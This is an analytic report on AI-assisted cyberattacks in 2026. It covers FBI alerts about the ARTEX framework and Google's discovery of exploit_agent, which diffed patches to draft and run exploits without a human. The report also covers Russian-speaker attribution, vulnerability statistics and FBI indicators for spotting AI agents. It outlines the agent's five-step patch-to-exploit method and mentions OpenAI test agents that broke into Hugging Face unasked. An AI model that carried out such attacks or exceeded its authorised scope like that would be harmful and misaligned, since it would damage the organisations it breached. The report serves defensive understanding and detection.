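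Some outside figures are consistent with a real increase. According to Greig, firms that help victims after a break-in told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. But these figures cover breaches of every kind, and the firms sell their help to victims.

Otto (2026) reported in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued alerts similar to CISA's. According to ThreatRoundup, the Swiss authorities have confirmed five attacks involving AI agents.

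Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn, another of the frameworks CISA names, to discover a zero-day while breaching several universities in Asia, according to Greig. This case may not fit CISA's view that the frameworks don't change which vulnerabilities attackers choose, though that view may still be right for the incidents CISA handled. If Amazon is right, patching known flaws would not have been enough to protect those universities.

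### Where the FBI's evidence comes from

Most of the striking numbers in the FLASH come from outside the bureau. The FBI cites one source for both the three-hour figure and the ConnectWise case, which appears from the content to be Microsoft. It cites three sources for the South Korean total, one for the number of exposed consoles, and five for the sentence that lists the ten targeted sectors and dates the misuse of ARTEX to August. Those five may not be independent, since security companies often build on each other's work.

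The August date depends on cases the FBI does not describe. The South Korean breaches came to light at the end of September, and Microsoft traces Storm-0940's use of ARTEX back only to September.

The FLASH's entries on how attackers broke in and moved through networks have no source notes, so they could come from the FBI's own cases or from research it did not cite line by line. The entries also include failed attempts. In one, security software blocked the attackers when they tried to reach the servers that control logins across a Windows network.

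The December PSA draws more clearly on the bureau's own work. The FBI says the details for telling ARTEX from other AI-driven activity come from "reports made to the FBI and FBI investigations". The PSA also describes scripts on the attackers' infrastructure, so someone must have examined at least part of that infrastructure directly. This evidence supports the technical details well, but it is weaker support for the claim that the campaigns reached organisations around the world, because an attacker who probed a login page did not necessarily get past it.

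The FBI named no victims in the PSA and did not say how many incidents had occurred. It also announced no arrests or charges and did not identify the people or groups responsible, according to Skinner.

Without these details, no one outside the investigation can check how many public bodies the campaigns broke into. Their absence does not mean that the FBI's cases are weak, since investigators often withhold such details while a case is open, and victims may have asked for anonymity.

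## What Google found and how far the attack was autonomous

The FBI drew on many cases and publications for its warnings, but Google's main finding comes from a single server that an attacker had left open to the internet. Google's researchers found exploit_agent on it, along with data stolen from victims, so they could examine the attacker's own software instead of inferring how it worked from network traffic. However, the server is evidence of only one operation, whose operator was careless enough to expose it.

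### How exploit_agent turned a patch into an attack

exploit_agent consists of several AI agents that share the work. The attacker had connected them to a mix of language models, as Riley reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026). Some were frontier models, the most capable ones available, and others ran locally, where no AI company could cut off access.

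The framework was aimed at popular web applications, which are programs that people use through a browser, such as a shop's checkout or a school's course pages. It repeated the same five steps:

1. It watched for new patches.
2. It compared the application's code before and after each patch.
3. It inferred from the changes which flaw the vendor had fixed.
4. It drafted an exploit for that flaw.
5. It ran the exploit.

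Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that exploit_agent could launch an attack without approval or further instructions. This last step makes it an attack system. Security researchers also compare patches and write exploits, often to check whether a fix works, but a person then decides what to do with the result.

### Why a patch gives away the flaw

In the dental practice example, the corrected booking software would have a few new lines that check for a login before the staff page opens. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that the old one lacks this check, and can then look for practices that still run the old version.

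A real software update may change hundreds of lines, and most of them may have nothing to do with security. Finding the security-related ones takes time and skill, and exploit_agent used language models to do it.

A vendor can delay publishing a description of the flaw, but it can't fix its customers' software without giving them the new code. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that a patch is public as soon as it is released but protects only those who have installed it.

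This method needs a patch to start from, so the exploits that exploit_agent produced by comparing versions were for N-days, flaws that already had a fix. An organisation that had installed the fix was safe from that exploit. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) accurately describes a system built to exploit weaknesses before companies had time to install updates, but a reader could easily take this to mean zero-days.

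GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on N-days than to hunt for zero-days. Riley says this is because the source material for a patched flaw is finite. Someone studying a security patch knows that a flaw exists and that it lies close to the changed lines, while finding a zero-day means searching a whole program without knowing whether it contains a usable flaw.

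An N-day exploit loses value to the attacker as more organisations update. A slow attacker finds fewer vulnerable systems, so automation is particularly useful for this kind of attack.

### What was on the server

Google's researchers described the machine as a staging server, where attackers keep tools and collect material during an operation. Besides exploit_agent and the stolen data, it held scripts for exploring a victim's internal network, guessing passwords and installing webshells. A webshell is a small program that an attacker leaves on a website's server to send it commands later. One script removed webshells that other attackers had planted, so the operator evidently expected to find sites that others had already broken into.

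The stolen data is strong evidence that the operator entered real organisations' systems, but weaker evidence that exploit_agent provided the access, because the operator also had password-guessing tools and could have used those instead.

Kelli Vanderlee, one of the Google report's four authors, told Information Age that the attacker had used language models to automate finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Her statement most naturally means that at least some of the automated attacks succeeded. Costello, an outside commentator on the research, spoke more cautiously of an attempted break-in.

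Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, as Matthews noted. The press accounts of the report also don't include the share of exploits that worked. exploit_agent might have compromised three websites or three hundred, which would justify very different levels of concern.

Markovic reported that a comment in a configuration file described its access keys as being for "auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The word "pilot" may mean that the operator was still testing the system, though people often keep such labels long after a trial ends.

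### What the Russian comments say about the operators

The comments in that configuration file were in Russian. According to Riley, the file also contained an instruction for whoever set up the framework to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". These keys are codes that let a program use an AI company's models and bill the use to an account.

The chat mentioned in the comment could be a group chat among the attackers or a conversation with an AI coding assistant that wrote the file for them. In either case, the comment's intended reader presumably understood Russian.

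Information Age rightly concludes only that a Russian speaker may have developed the framework, operated it, or both. Attackers share and sell their tools, so the developer and the operator may be different people. Still, notes about where to put the keys are better evidence about the operator than the language of an ARTEX console, because each user fills in a configuration file.

Comments are also easy to fake, but deliberate deception seems unlikely here because the attacker left the server open by mistake and would not have expected researchers to read its files.

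None of this connects the operation to the Russian government. Many people outside Russia speak Russian, and many criminals inside it have no government role. Otto reported that the researchers did not name a group or a state, and that the attribution to Russian speakers was based on the comments. "Russian-speaking hackers" is therefore a fair description, but "Russian hackers" goes further than the evidence, and "Russia" goes much further.

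Data about the victims pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. The French news article *Google a repéré des pirates* (Loupia, 2026) gave this interest prominence, but it does little to identify the operators. A spy might want access to a news site, but a criminal can also make money from one by sending its visitors to fraudulent pages or selling the access. The operators might not even have chosen French sites deliberately, if the vulnerable software happened to be common on them.

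### The "first fully automated cyberattack", stage by stage

Otto's article is headlined "Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack", and its opening sentence describes an attack with no human involved "at any stage of the intrusion". The sentence Otto quotes from Google is narrower, referring to attackers using such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation".

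The two descriptions differ because an intrusion normally continues after the exploit works. The attacker still has to explore the network, get access to more accounts or machines, find valuable data and copy it out. The table shows what the published findings establish about each stage.

| Stage | What Google found | Did a person have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Building and configuring the system | A configuration file with instructions for entering keys | Yes |
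| Choosing whom to attack | Signs of interest in French websites | Unknown |
| Noticing a patch and inferring the flaw | exploit_agent did this continuously | No |
| Writing the exploit | exploit_agent did this | No |
| Running the exploit | exploit_agent did this automatically | No |
| Exploring the network, guessing passwords, installing webshells | Scripts for these tasks | Unknown |
| Copying out data | Stolen data on the server | Unknown |

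The three stages marked "No" match Google's wording and are the same three that Vanderlee listed. The evidence for the later stages consists of scripts and stolen data. A script automates a task once it is started, but the coverage doesn't establish whether exploit_agent or a person started these.

Otto may have had more information from Google than the article quotes, and the broader claim is plausible. ARTEX and similar frameworks already automate much of what happens after a break-in, so an attacker could connect the two kinds of software. But nobody has published evidence that this attacker did so.

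Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, limited the headline to the claim that Google's evidence supports best. Loupia wrote that the hackers had left all the work to AI, from the search for flaws to the attack itself. That is also close to Google's claim if "the attack" means running the exploit. Google's statement accompanying the report, "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" (quoted by Matthews), made the broader reading more likely.

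In the automated stages, the system worked out flaws that vendors had already found and fixed, although Google's term "vulnerability discovery" suggests that it found unknown ones. "Without a human in the loop" means that the process could continue without a person, but someone may still have watched the results and stepped in when something broke.

People also built or obtained the framework, connected the models, paid for them or stole access, and set the system running. After that, exploit_agent could respond to a patch that came out while its operator was asleep. This is a real change from attacks in which a person has to read each patch announcement and decide whether it is worth the effort.

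### How long it took

It is unknown how quickly exploit_agent turned a patch into a working exploit. Otto, Riley, Markovic and Matthews all describe the process, but none says how long it took. "Continuously" and "automatically" describe how the software was set up, and a system set up that way can still be slow.

The best available figures are from a different case, which Riley also took from Google's report. In late August, attackers combined two zero-day flaws in print-management software from the Australian company PaperCut. After the flaws became public, security researchers and the firm Huntress used language models to produce working exploits within a day.

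Four days after the disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. The attackers are thought to have built their exploits with language models, and Information Age reports that they also used the models to compile lists of targets. Within minutes of breaking into one organisation's network, they had gained domain administrator access, which gives control of a whole Windows network.

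These times may not apply to exploit_agent. The one-day figure comes from skilled defenders, who may have had more to work with than the patch, and the four-day figure includes everything the attackers did before GreyNoise saw them. Still, the times make it plausible that an attacker with language models can use a newly disclosed flaw within days, in which case an organisation that installs updates monthly would often be too late.

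### Earlier claims to a first

In the previous edition of Google's quarterly tracker, published on 8 September, GTIG said it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines deployed against real targets, according to Riley. Google's researchers changed that assessment within about ten weeks. Vanderlee called exploit_agent the first example "that we identified", so other attackers may have done the same without being noticed. An operator who protected the server properly would have been much harder to find.

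Two well-known earlier reports had also announced firsts. In one, published in November 2025, the AI company Anthropic said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each attack.

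In that campaign, Claude also collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted stolen data, so AI handled more of the intrusion than Google has established for exploit_agent. The evidence that no people were involved is stronger for exploit_agent, at least between the patch and the attack. Which one has the better claim to being the first autonomous attack depends on whether the range of automated tasks or the lack of human involvement matters more.

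GTIG had earlier claimed, on 11 May 2026, that a prominent cybercrime group had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day flaw in a popular open-source web administration tool, Notebookcheck reported. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check that many systems require after a password. GTIG had high confidence that a model had written the code, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

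The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google found the flaw first and worked with the vendor to fix it. The Next Web wrote that Google had disrupted the operation, while Notebookcheck reported only that Google believed it may have. In both accounts, an AI model helped criminals prepare the attack, whereas the software in the exploit_agent case also carried out the attack in that case.

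Another report, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, comes closer to Google's November finding. It described an agent that used a DeepSeek model to look for vulnerabilities on its own, download public exploit code and try it against targets. The researchers could see the operation because the agent had accidentally exposed its own files. This agent used exploits other people had published, while exploit_agent wrote them from the patches. Google's claim is still consistent with this report if it covers writing the exploit, but the report weakens the case for a headline about the first autonomous attack.

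People other than attackers were also running such agents. Otto mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during the summer. OpenAI was testing the agents and had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. Google's wording excludes this case because it refers to threat actors, meaning people or groups who attack others on purpose, whereas the phrase "first fully automated cyberattack" has no such limit.

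### Cairn, PentAGI and a framework under construction

Google also reported that attackers used open-source frameworks similar to ARTEX. Its evidence concerns the automation of individual steps in an intrusion, and Google did not describe these cases as free of human involvement.

One attacker used Cairn, a multi-agent framework, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Matthews refers to several organisations, but Riley and Otto both describe a single case. Riley reported that another attacker built a customised platform on PentAGI and used it between late August and early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. The number of organisations scanned would be a poor measure of the damage, because scanning a system doesn't mean breaking into it.

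According to Markovic, the users of such frameworks include criminals seeking money and suspected Chinese espionage groups. Google also found evidence that one group linked to China was still building its own attack framework, probably for espionage. The coverage mentions no victims of this framework. A private framework would be harder for defenders to study than Cairn or PentAGI, whose code is public.

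Markovic reports that the open-source tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and adapt their tactics to the target's responses. The qualification "simple" is consistent with the FBI's account of ARTEX, in which attackers got in through weak passwords and forgotten portals.

### The PHP patches and the exploits that did not work

On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released fixes for two critical flaws. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day. According to the headline, OpenAI's technology found the flaws. OpenAI called the discovery one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory.

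PHP's developers had known something about one of the flaws since a security audit in 2024, as Greig reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). Work on a fix stalled repeatedly over months because the developers couldn't agree on an approach. Their concerns included breaking existing software and giving attackers a new way to knock servers offline. They also knew of no way to use the flaw to run code on someone else's server. The problem became urgent after AI companies reviewed it in August.

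The release gave attackers the kind of material that exploit_agent was built to use. Otto reported that hundreds of supposed exploits for the two flaws appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

The number of exploits in circulation can be a misleading measure of a threat. A language model can quickly write code that looks like an exploit, and the person who publishes it may never have tested it. Defenders still have to find out which exploits work, and that takes time they could spend installing the patch. The high failure rate is also not very reassuring, because one working exploit among hundreds of failures would be enough for an attacker.

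exploit_agent can draft an exploit and run it, but the exploit may not work. An automated system can keep trying with little effort from its operator, who can therefore tolerate a failure rate that would soon make a person working by hand give up or look for help. The failed attempts still leave traces, as they do with ARTEX.

### Known flaws at greater speed

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, gave a more sober assessment than Google's slogan about a new era. He said attackers are mostly still targeting "known, unfixed issues" rather than using groundbreaking methods, but are doing so much faster and on a larger scale. Matthews reported the comment the day after Google published its findings.

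Vanderlee called the use of language models in real attacks a "critical inflection point for defenders". This is compatible with Hultquist's statement, because Hultquist was talking about how attackers get in and Vanderlee mainly about how fast they do it. exploit_agent fits both descriptions because it attacked flaws that vendors had already fixed, without waiting for a person to study each fix.

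There are exceptions to Hultquist's assessment, which he qualified with "for the most part." The PaperCut attacks began with zero-days, and Amazon linked Cairn to the discovery of another zero-day at universities in Asia. Installing every patch on the day of its release would not have stopped those attacks at the start, but it would have worked against the method Google found on the server.

Hultquist also said that security teams would need more automated defences. The recommendation serves Google's commercial interests, but the evidence also supports it. If attackers can respond to a patch at any hour, an organisation whose staff install updates by hand during office hours is at a disadvantage.

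In its report, Google calls it "highly likely" that attackers will keep using these frameworks against organisations worldwide, because the frameworks are easy to start using and can take on new exploits and more targets with little extra work. The spread of ARTEX makes this forecast credible for attack frameworks in general. For exploit_agent, the public evidence is still limited to one installation, and it isn't known whether anyone else has the code.

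Google's researchers also expect the frameworks to need less human involvement and become stealthier as the models improve. Costello thinks well-resourced state groups will keep an edge in long, carefully targeted operations. He also told Information Age that AI lowers the cost of work that smaller criminal groups, including ransomware crews, might once have needed a specialist to do. Turning a patch into an exploit is one example of such work.

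## What the reported 142% rise in AI-related vulnerabilities measures

exploit_agent needs newly patched flaws to work on, and in 2026 the supply grew quickly. One figure in circulation puts the rise in "AI-related vulnerabilities" at 142%. Its origin is unknown, and so are the periods it compares and the kind of flaw it counts.

Neither the FBI nor Google is known to have published the 142% figure, but it could easily be misattributed to them because news coverage often treats their warnings together. Stevenson (2026) quoted the FBI's ARTEX alert alongside Google's November report in *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* covered Google's findings two days later. Neither article mentions a 142% rise.

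A 142% rise means 2.42 times as many as before. It could describe growth from 50 flaws to 121, or from 40,000 to 96,800.

### What "AI-related" can mean

Suppose the dental practice adds a chatbot to its website, and a patient gets it to reveal someone else's appointments. That is a flaw in an AI product. If a researcher used a language model to find the missing login check in the booking software, that is a flaw found with AI, though the flaw itself has nothing to do with AI. A writer might also call the whole rise in recorded vulnerabilities AI-related, reasoning that AI tools caused most of it. That total includes flaws that people found by hand in ordinary software.

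The categories overlap, since a language model could also find the flaw in the chatbot. But one count is under a thousand flaws in a quarter, while the other is over 100,000 in less than a year.

### Flaws in AI products

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, counts 2,130 vulnerabilities in AI systems in 2025, up 34.6% from 2024. The public catalogue gained about 48,200 CVEs in 2025, so flaws in AI systems made up roughly 4% of them.

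Kaspersky (2026), another security company, recorded 935 vulnerabilities in AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. The most common problems were weak access controls, faulty login checks and injection, in which an attacker slips commands into text that a program handles. Kaspersky rated 119 of the 935 as critical, almost five times as many as at the end of 2025, so the critical share fell by about half.

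Kaspersky's and Trend Micro's figures can't form a single trend. Kaspersky's tenfold rise implies about 94 flaws in the last quarter of 2025, whereas Trend Micro's total for that year averages more than 530 a quarter. The companies must define an AI product differently or draw on different records. Comparing Trend Micro's 2025 quarterly average with Kaspersky's 935 would give a meaningless rise of about 75%.

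HackerOne (2025), which runs a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws, announced a 210% increase in AI vulnerability reports. It also said that organisations' adoption of AI programmes had grown by 270%. If that means more companies were inviting outsiders to test their AI systems, that alone could explain the extra reports.

### Flaws found with AI

By late July 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had identified 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI, according to The Next Web. This is probably a large undercount, because researchers don't have to say which tools they used.

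Some of the evidence for AI's role is indirect. In a May article, VulnCheck reported that CVEs had risen by 563% in Google's Chrome browser and by over 170% in Apache's software. The firm suspected that AI tools had contributed to the rise in Chrome, partly because Google was taking part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a powerful model for securing their software. But VulnCheck had no confirmation of which tools Google had used. The evidence is better for Firefox, whose developers had said they applied an early version of Anthropic's model to the browser.

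Another measure is how often researchers say they used AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes vulnerability reports sent to the company, which protects WordPress websites. Researchers said they had used AI for 16% of the reports in the first full week of tracking, and by April the share was about 66%. Wordfence pays the same reward either way, so researchers have little reason to lie. However, AI use could mean anything from an agent finding the flaw by itself to a chatbot tidying up the report.

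Submissions to Wordfence also began rising in October 2025 and reached 453% above their earlier level. If about a third of the new total still involved no AI, there were nearly twice as many reports without AI as there had been reports of any kind before the increase. Either some researchers didn't mention that they had used AI, or something else was also increasing the number of reports.

Flaws found with AI also seem to be more serious than others. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports GTIG's finding that half of them allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. *Google попередила про небезпечне прискорення кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) puts the share among other flaws at about 26%. Language models may be particularly good at finding such flaws, but the difference may also arise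 because researchers point the models at the most dangerous parts of a program, or mention AI more often when the find is impressive.

### The rise in all recorded flaws

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that GTIG counted 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. That is a rise of 113%. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reported that VulnCheck's total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

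These two sources are consistent only if the growth continued after August or VulnCheck counts more broadly. If monthly disclosures had risen linearly from January to August, the total would have been about 63,000 by the end of August. Another two and a half months at August's rate would bring it to about 90,000, some 10,000 short of VulnCheck's figure.

Forecasters did not expect so many CVEs. Around mid-2026, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, raised its forecast for the year to roughly 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

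VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, Clubic reported. This is plausible given the timing and the number of large vendors searching their own products for flaws, but it is still an inference. The 1,061 flaws with a known AI credit in July are a tiny part of the increase.

FIRST's forecasters also pointed to structural changes in reporting. When a vendor that used to group several flaws under one number starts publishing a separate entry for each, the total rises even if its software is no worse. Epoch AI, a research group, suggested that part of a spike in severe flaws came from greater interest in looking for bugs. AI tools could also have prompted that interest, so the two causes are hard to separate.

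### Whether 142% could describe all vulnerabilities

The 142% figure may compare all the vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 up to mid-November with those recorded by the same date in 2025. If the 48,200 CVEs of 2025 had appeared evenly over the year, there would have been about 42,100 by then. A 142% rise from that number gives about 102,000, close to VulnCheck's total.

This is only a hypothesis. Nobody can check it directly without the original source, but other published figures show how well it fits. For example, the security company Rapid7 counted 8,539 high-severity disclosures, up from 4,268 a year earlier, according to Cyber Daily.

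| What rose | Figures from | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in AI systems, 2024 to 2025 | Trend Micro | 34.6% |
| High-severity flaws, year on year | Cyber Daily | 100% |
| All flaws, from the whole of 2025 to 2026 up to mid-November | Clubic | At least 107% |
| All flaws, January to August 2026 | Greig | 113% |
| All flaws, up to mid-November in both years | Clubic, with an estimate for 2025 | About 138% to 142% |
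| AI vulnerability reports on one platform | HackerOne | 210% |
| Flaws in AI services, end of 2025 to mid-2026 | Kaspersky | About 900% |

In the table, only the like-for-like comparison of all flaws comes close to 142%. A total of exactly 100,000 would mean a rise of about 138%, and a total of about 102,000 would mean a rise of 142%. A total of 100,000 would also give 142% if about 41,300 flaws had appeared by mid-November 2025, slightly fewer than estimated. The real count for that date would show whether the arithmetic works, but not whether the person who produced the figure calculated it this way.

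A close match is weak evidence because there are many ways to count vulnerabilities and many periods to compare, so some combination was likely to produce a figure near 142%.

The 142% could also literally mean a rise in the number of flaws in AI systems. If Trend Micro's count of these flaws rose by that much in 2026, it would reach about 5,150. That total would not be surprising, since Kaspersky recorded 935 in a single quarter and seems to count more narrowly. The 142% could also come from a company that has published neither its method nor its data.

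If the hypothesis is right, "AI-related" is a misleading label, because most of the flaws counted are not in AI products and many have no known connection to AI. Headlines can blur this distinction. *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, credits AI with the finding in its headline, but the article discusses a surge in discovered flaws more generally.

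The date the data was collected also matters because, as Epoch AI notes, CVE records change after publication as people score and amend them. Revisions raised Epoch AI's highest monthly count of severe flaws before Anthropic's Mythos model by 11%, from about 440 to about 490. If the baseline behind the 142% grew by as much, the rise would shrink to about 117%. The total number of CVEs probably changes less than the number rated severe, since a flaw counts towards the total before anyone has scored it.

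Anyone who sees the 142% figure in a briefing or sales presentation should ask what it counts and which periods it compares. Without those details, the GTIG and VulnCheck totals are better evidence of how fast the catalogue is growing.

### Why more recorded flaws need not mean more attacks

A new entry in the catalogue means someone has found and reported a flaw. The flaw may have been in the software for years, available to any attacker who noticed it. If the vendor finds it before attackers do and customers install the fix, the count rises even though the risk of attack has fallen.

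Much of the growth seems to come from such searches by defenders. Epoch AI reports Anthropic's claim that Project Glasswing alone has found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Doug Turner, Chrome's director of engineering, attributed the "unprecedented scale and speed" of discovery at Google to better AI models and more investment, The Star reported. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a VulnCheck researcher who said in July that AI was, for the time being, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation.

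Finding more flaws can make organisations that update quickly safer and those that don't easier to attack. Chrome installs most updates automatically, so most computers that run it soon get Google's fixes. On the dental practice's neglected booking page, each fix that nobody installs leaves another N-day, a publicly known flaw that attackers can still use.

The number of flaws is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Attackers needed only two flaws in PaperCut's print software for a campaign against hundreds of organisations, while thousands of other flaws may never be exploited. The ConnectWise attackers had a stolen credential, so they did not need an unpatched flaw in customers' systems.

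Still, the part of the increase that involves missing authentication should concern an organisation worried about ARTEX. Cyber Daily reported that these disclosures rose by 247% in a year in Rapid7's data. The dental practice's open staff page had this kind of flaw, which the FBI lists for ARTEX.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

Attackers exploit a small share of recorded vulnerabilities. VulnCheck put the share at 1.4% in July 2026, down from 2.7% in late 2023, according to The Next Web. Clubic reported that it was still near 1.4% in mid-November. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%.

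The similar rates suggest that attackers don't favour flaws found with AI, even though these flaws more often allow remote code execution. But 14 cases is a small sample, and seven more would have raised the rate to 2%. Many of the flaws were also new, and VulnCheck's researcher cautioned that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after disclosure and that large AI-assisted searches such as Project Glasswing began only in April and May.

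Even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit rises with the total. At a rate of 1.4%, they would exploit about 675 of 48,200 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000, so security teams would have about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with.

VulnCheck's July data show a smaller increase than this calculation. CVEs rose 45% and known exploited vulnerabilities rose 10%, so the exploited share fell by about a quarter. About 200 vulnerabilities were attacked within 31 days of disclosure, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. This is evidence against a sudden acceleration in exploitation in the first half of the year, at least for software as a whole.

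Other counts of exploitation gave different results:

| Figures from | Whose count | Change in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The Star | US government catalogue, to late July | No rise |
| The Next Web | VulnCheck, to late July | Up 10% |
| Cyber Daily | Rapid7, reported in August | Slight fall, to 40 |
| Greig | GTIG, January to August | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

GTIG's figures show the clearest increase, from an average of fewer than 11 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 to nearly 18 in 2026, a rise of about two-thirds. Woollacott (2026), also citing Google, reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. That percentage doesn't follow from GTIG's two totals, so it probably comes from a different comparison, perhaps between months within 2026.

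GTIG's count is consistent with the steady share in VulnCheck's data. If GTIG recorded roughly 63,000 disclosures in the first eight months of 2026, 141 exploited flaws would be about 0.2% of them, compared with about 0.3% for 2025 (127 out of 48,200). The number of exploited flaws rose in GTIG's data too, but their share stayed about the same or fell slightly.

Both percentages are far below VulnCheck's 1.4%, so the two teams must count exploitation differently. According to Greig, GTIG's totals cover flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, which leaves out old flaws that attackers are still using. VulnCheck may also accept a wider range of evidence. Dividing GTIG's 141 by VulnCheck's 100,000 would therefore be misleading.

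The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, maintained by the US agency CISA, is probably too narrow to show every change in exploitation. The Next Web described attackers who combined two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, to collect credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and try to move deeper into the network. Neither flaw was in the catalogue at the time. If the catalogue's figures stay flat, CISA has not confirmed more exploitation, but actual exploitation may still have increased.

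Timing could explain some of the remaining disagreement. The Star's and The Next Web's figures stop in July, soon after the major searches began, while GTIG's run to the end of August. All of these figures probably understate exploitation in 2026, because the counts are likely to grow as investigators uncover older incidents.

### Zero-days and patched flaws

Greig reported that GTIG attributed the rise in exploitation in 2026 to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". exploit_agent is an example of this quick exploit-building.

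Zero-day counts can depend on how the term is defined. In its review of 2025, Google defined a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. The usual definition is narrower because it also requires that the vendor not yet know about the flaw. PHP's developers had known about one of their critical flaws since 2024 but released a fix only in October 2026. If attackers had exploited it in September 2026, it would have been a zero-day by Google's definition but not by the usual one.

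Google counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025 by its own definition, or seven to eight a month. An unconfirmed count puts the number for August 2026 at 22. If that is correct and uses the same definition, August had almost three times as many as an average month in 2025. August would also have been exceptional for 2026, since 22 is more than GTIG's monthly average that year for all exploited flaws.

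One such month would not overturn GTIG's conclusion about the first eight months. Zero-days tend to come in clusters because attackers often need more than one to get in, and the PaperCut campaign used two in late August. If the monthly number stayed near 22 for several months, it would weaken the case for faster patching as the main response. For flaws that already have a patch, the growing catalogue makes it more important to decide which to fix first.

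## How to recognise an automated intrusion from the FBI's indicators

Installing patches in the right order doesn't stop an attacker who has a stolen credential or a zero-day, so an organisation also needs to notice attacks as they happen. In the December PSA, the FBI describes behaviour common to AI agents, lists traces specific to ARTEX, and publishes IP addresses. Attackers can change an address or a file name in minutes. An agent's behaviour is harder to change, but many harmless programs behave in much the same way.

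### Behaviour that suggests an AI agent

According to the FBI, AI agents typically make decisions and modify failed requests quickly, and use credentials they have just discovered. They may also query several APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, in quick succession. The FBI lists these queries under ARTEX but notes that other AI frameworks make them too, so they don't prove that an attacker used ARTEX.

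Speed is the easiest of these signs to measure. Zhang et al. (2025), in *The Agent Behavior*, timed an AI agent and a person on security tasks. The agent took 68.2 seconds and the person 615, about nine times as long. But speed can only rule out a person typing, not an ordinary script. *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025) describes a honeypot (a decoy system that attracts attackers) that recorded 12,224 connection attempts. The average session lasted 4.23 seconds after the researchers excluded the longest ones, and they thought the short sessions came from automated scripts.

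An AI agent can be slower than a script because the language model has to produce an answer before each new step. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, or roughly one every 13 seconds. A person would struggle to keep up that pace, while a script would usually finish much sooner. A pace between the two may therefore be a better sign of an agent than extreme speed, but it isn't a reliable test because agents can also run scripts. The FBI's FLASH describes attackers checking what stolen cloud credentials let them do, with each check taking less than a second.

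Changes to failed requests can reveal more. An agent can read an error message and adapt, unlike a scanner with a fixed list. If a server replies that a booking number is missing, the agent adds one to its next request. Harmless programs also retry, but they tend to make the same correction every time, as when a phone app renews an expired login. Ten different corrections within a minute, each based on the previous error message, look more like the work of an agent. They could also come from a developer using an AI assistant to connect new software, so a security team should check with its own developers and partners.

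An attacker's agent that finds a password can try it elsewhere within seconds, while a person first has to notice it and decide where it might work. Speed alone doesn't prove an intrusion, though, because many cloud systems give legitimate programs temporary keys that they use immediately. It is more useful to check whether whoever used the credential had a legitimate way to get it. For example, a login from an unfamiliar server with a backup program's key would be suspicious.

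Bursts of queries are the weakest sign, because a single web page may call a dozen APIs as it loads, and monitoring services and search engines also send many requests quickly. *FP-Agent* (2026) cites Cloudflare's estimate that AI bots accounted for 8.7% of web page traffic in 2025, and notes that much AI-driven traffic is benign. A visit from an AI agent is therefore not enough to establish an attack.

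Regular activity at all hours can be misleading too. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), researchers asked language models to look for logins without daily breaks, with unusually even timing or at extreme speed. A nightly backup can also be evenly timed and extremely fast. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that simple detectors raised false alarms on regular traffic in artificial data. A language model with notes about normal backups did better, but the same notes might help an attacker who kept to a regular schedule avoid detection.

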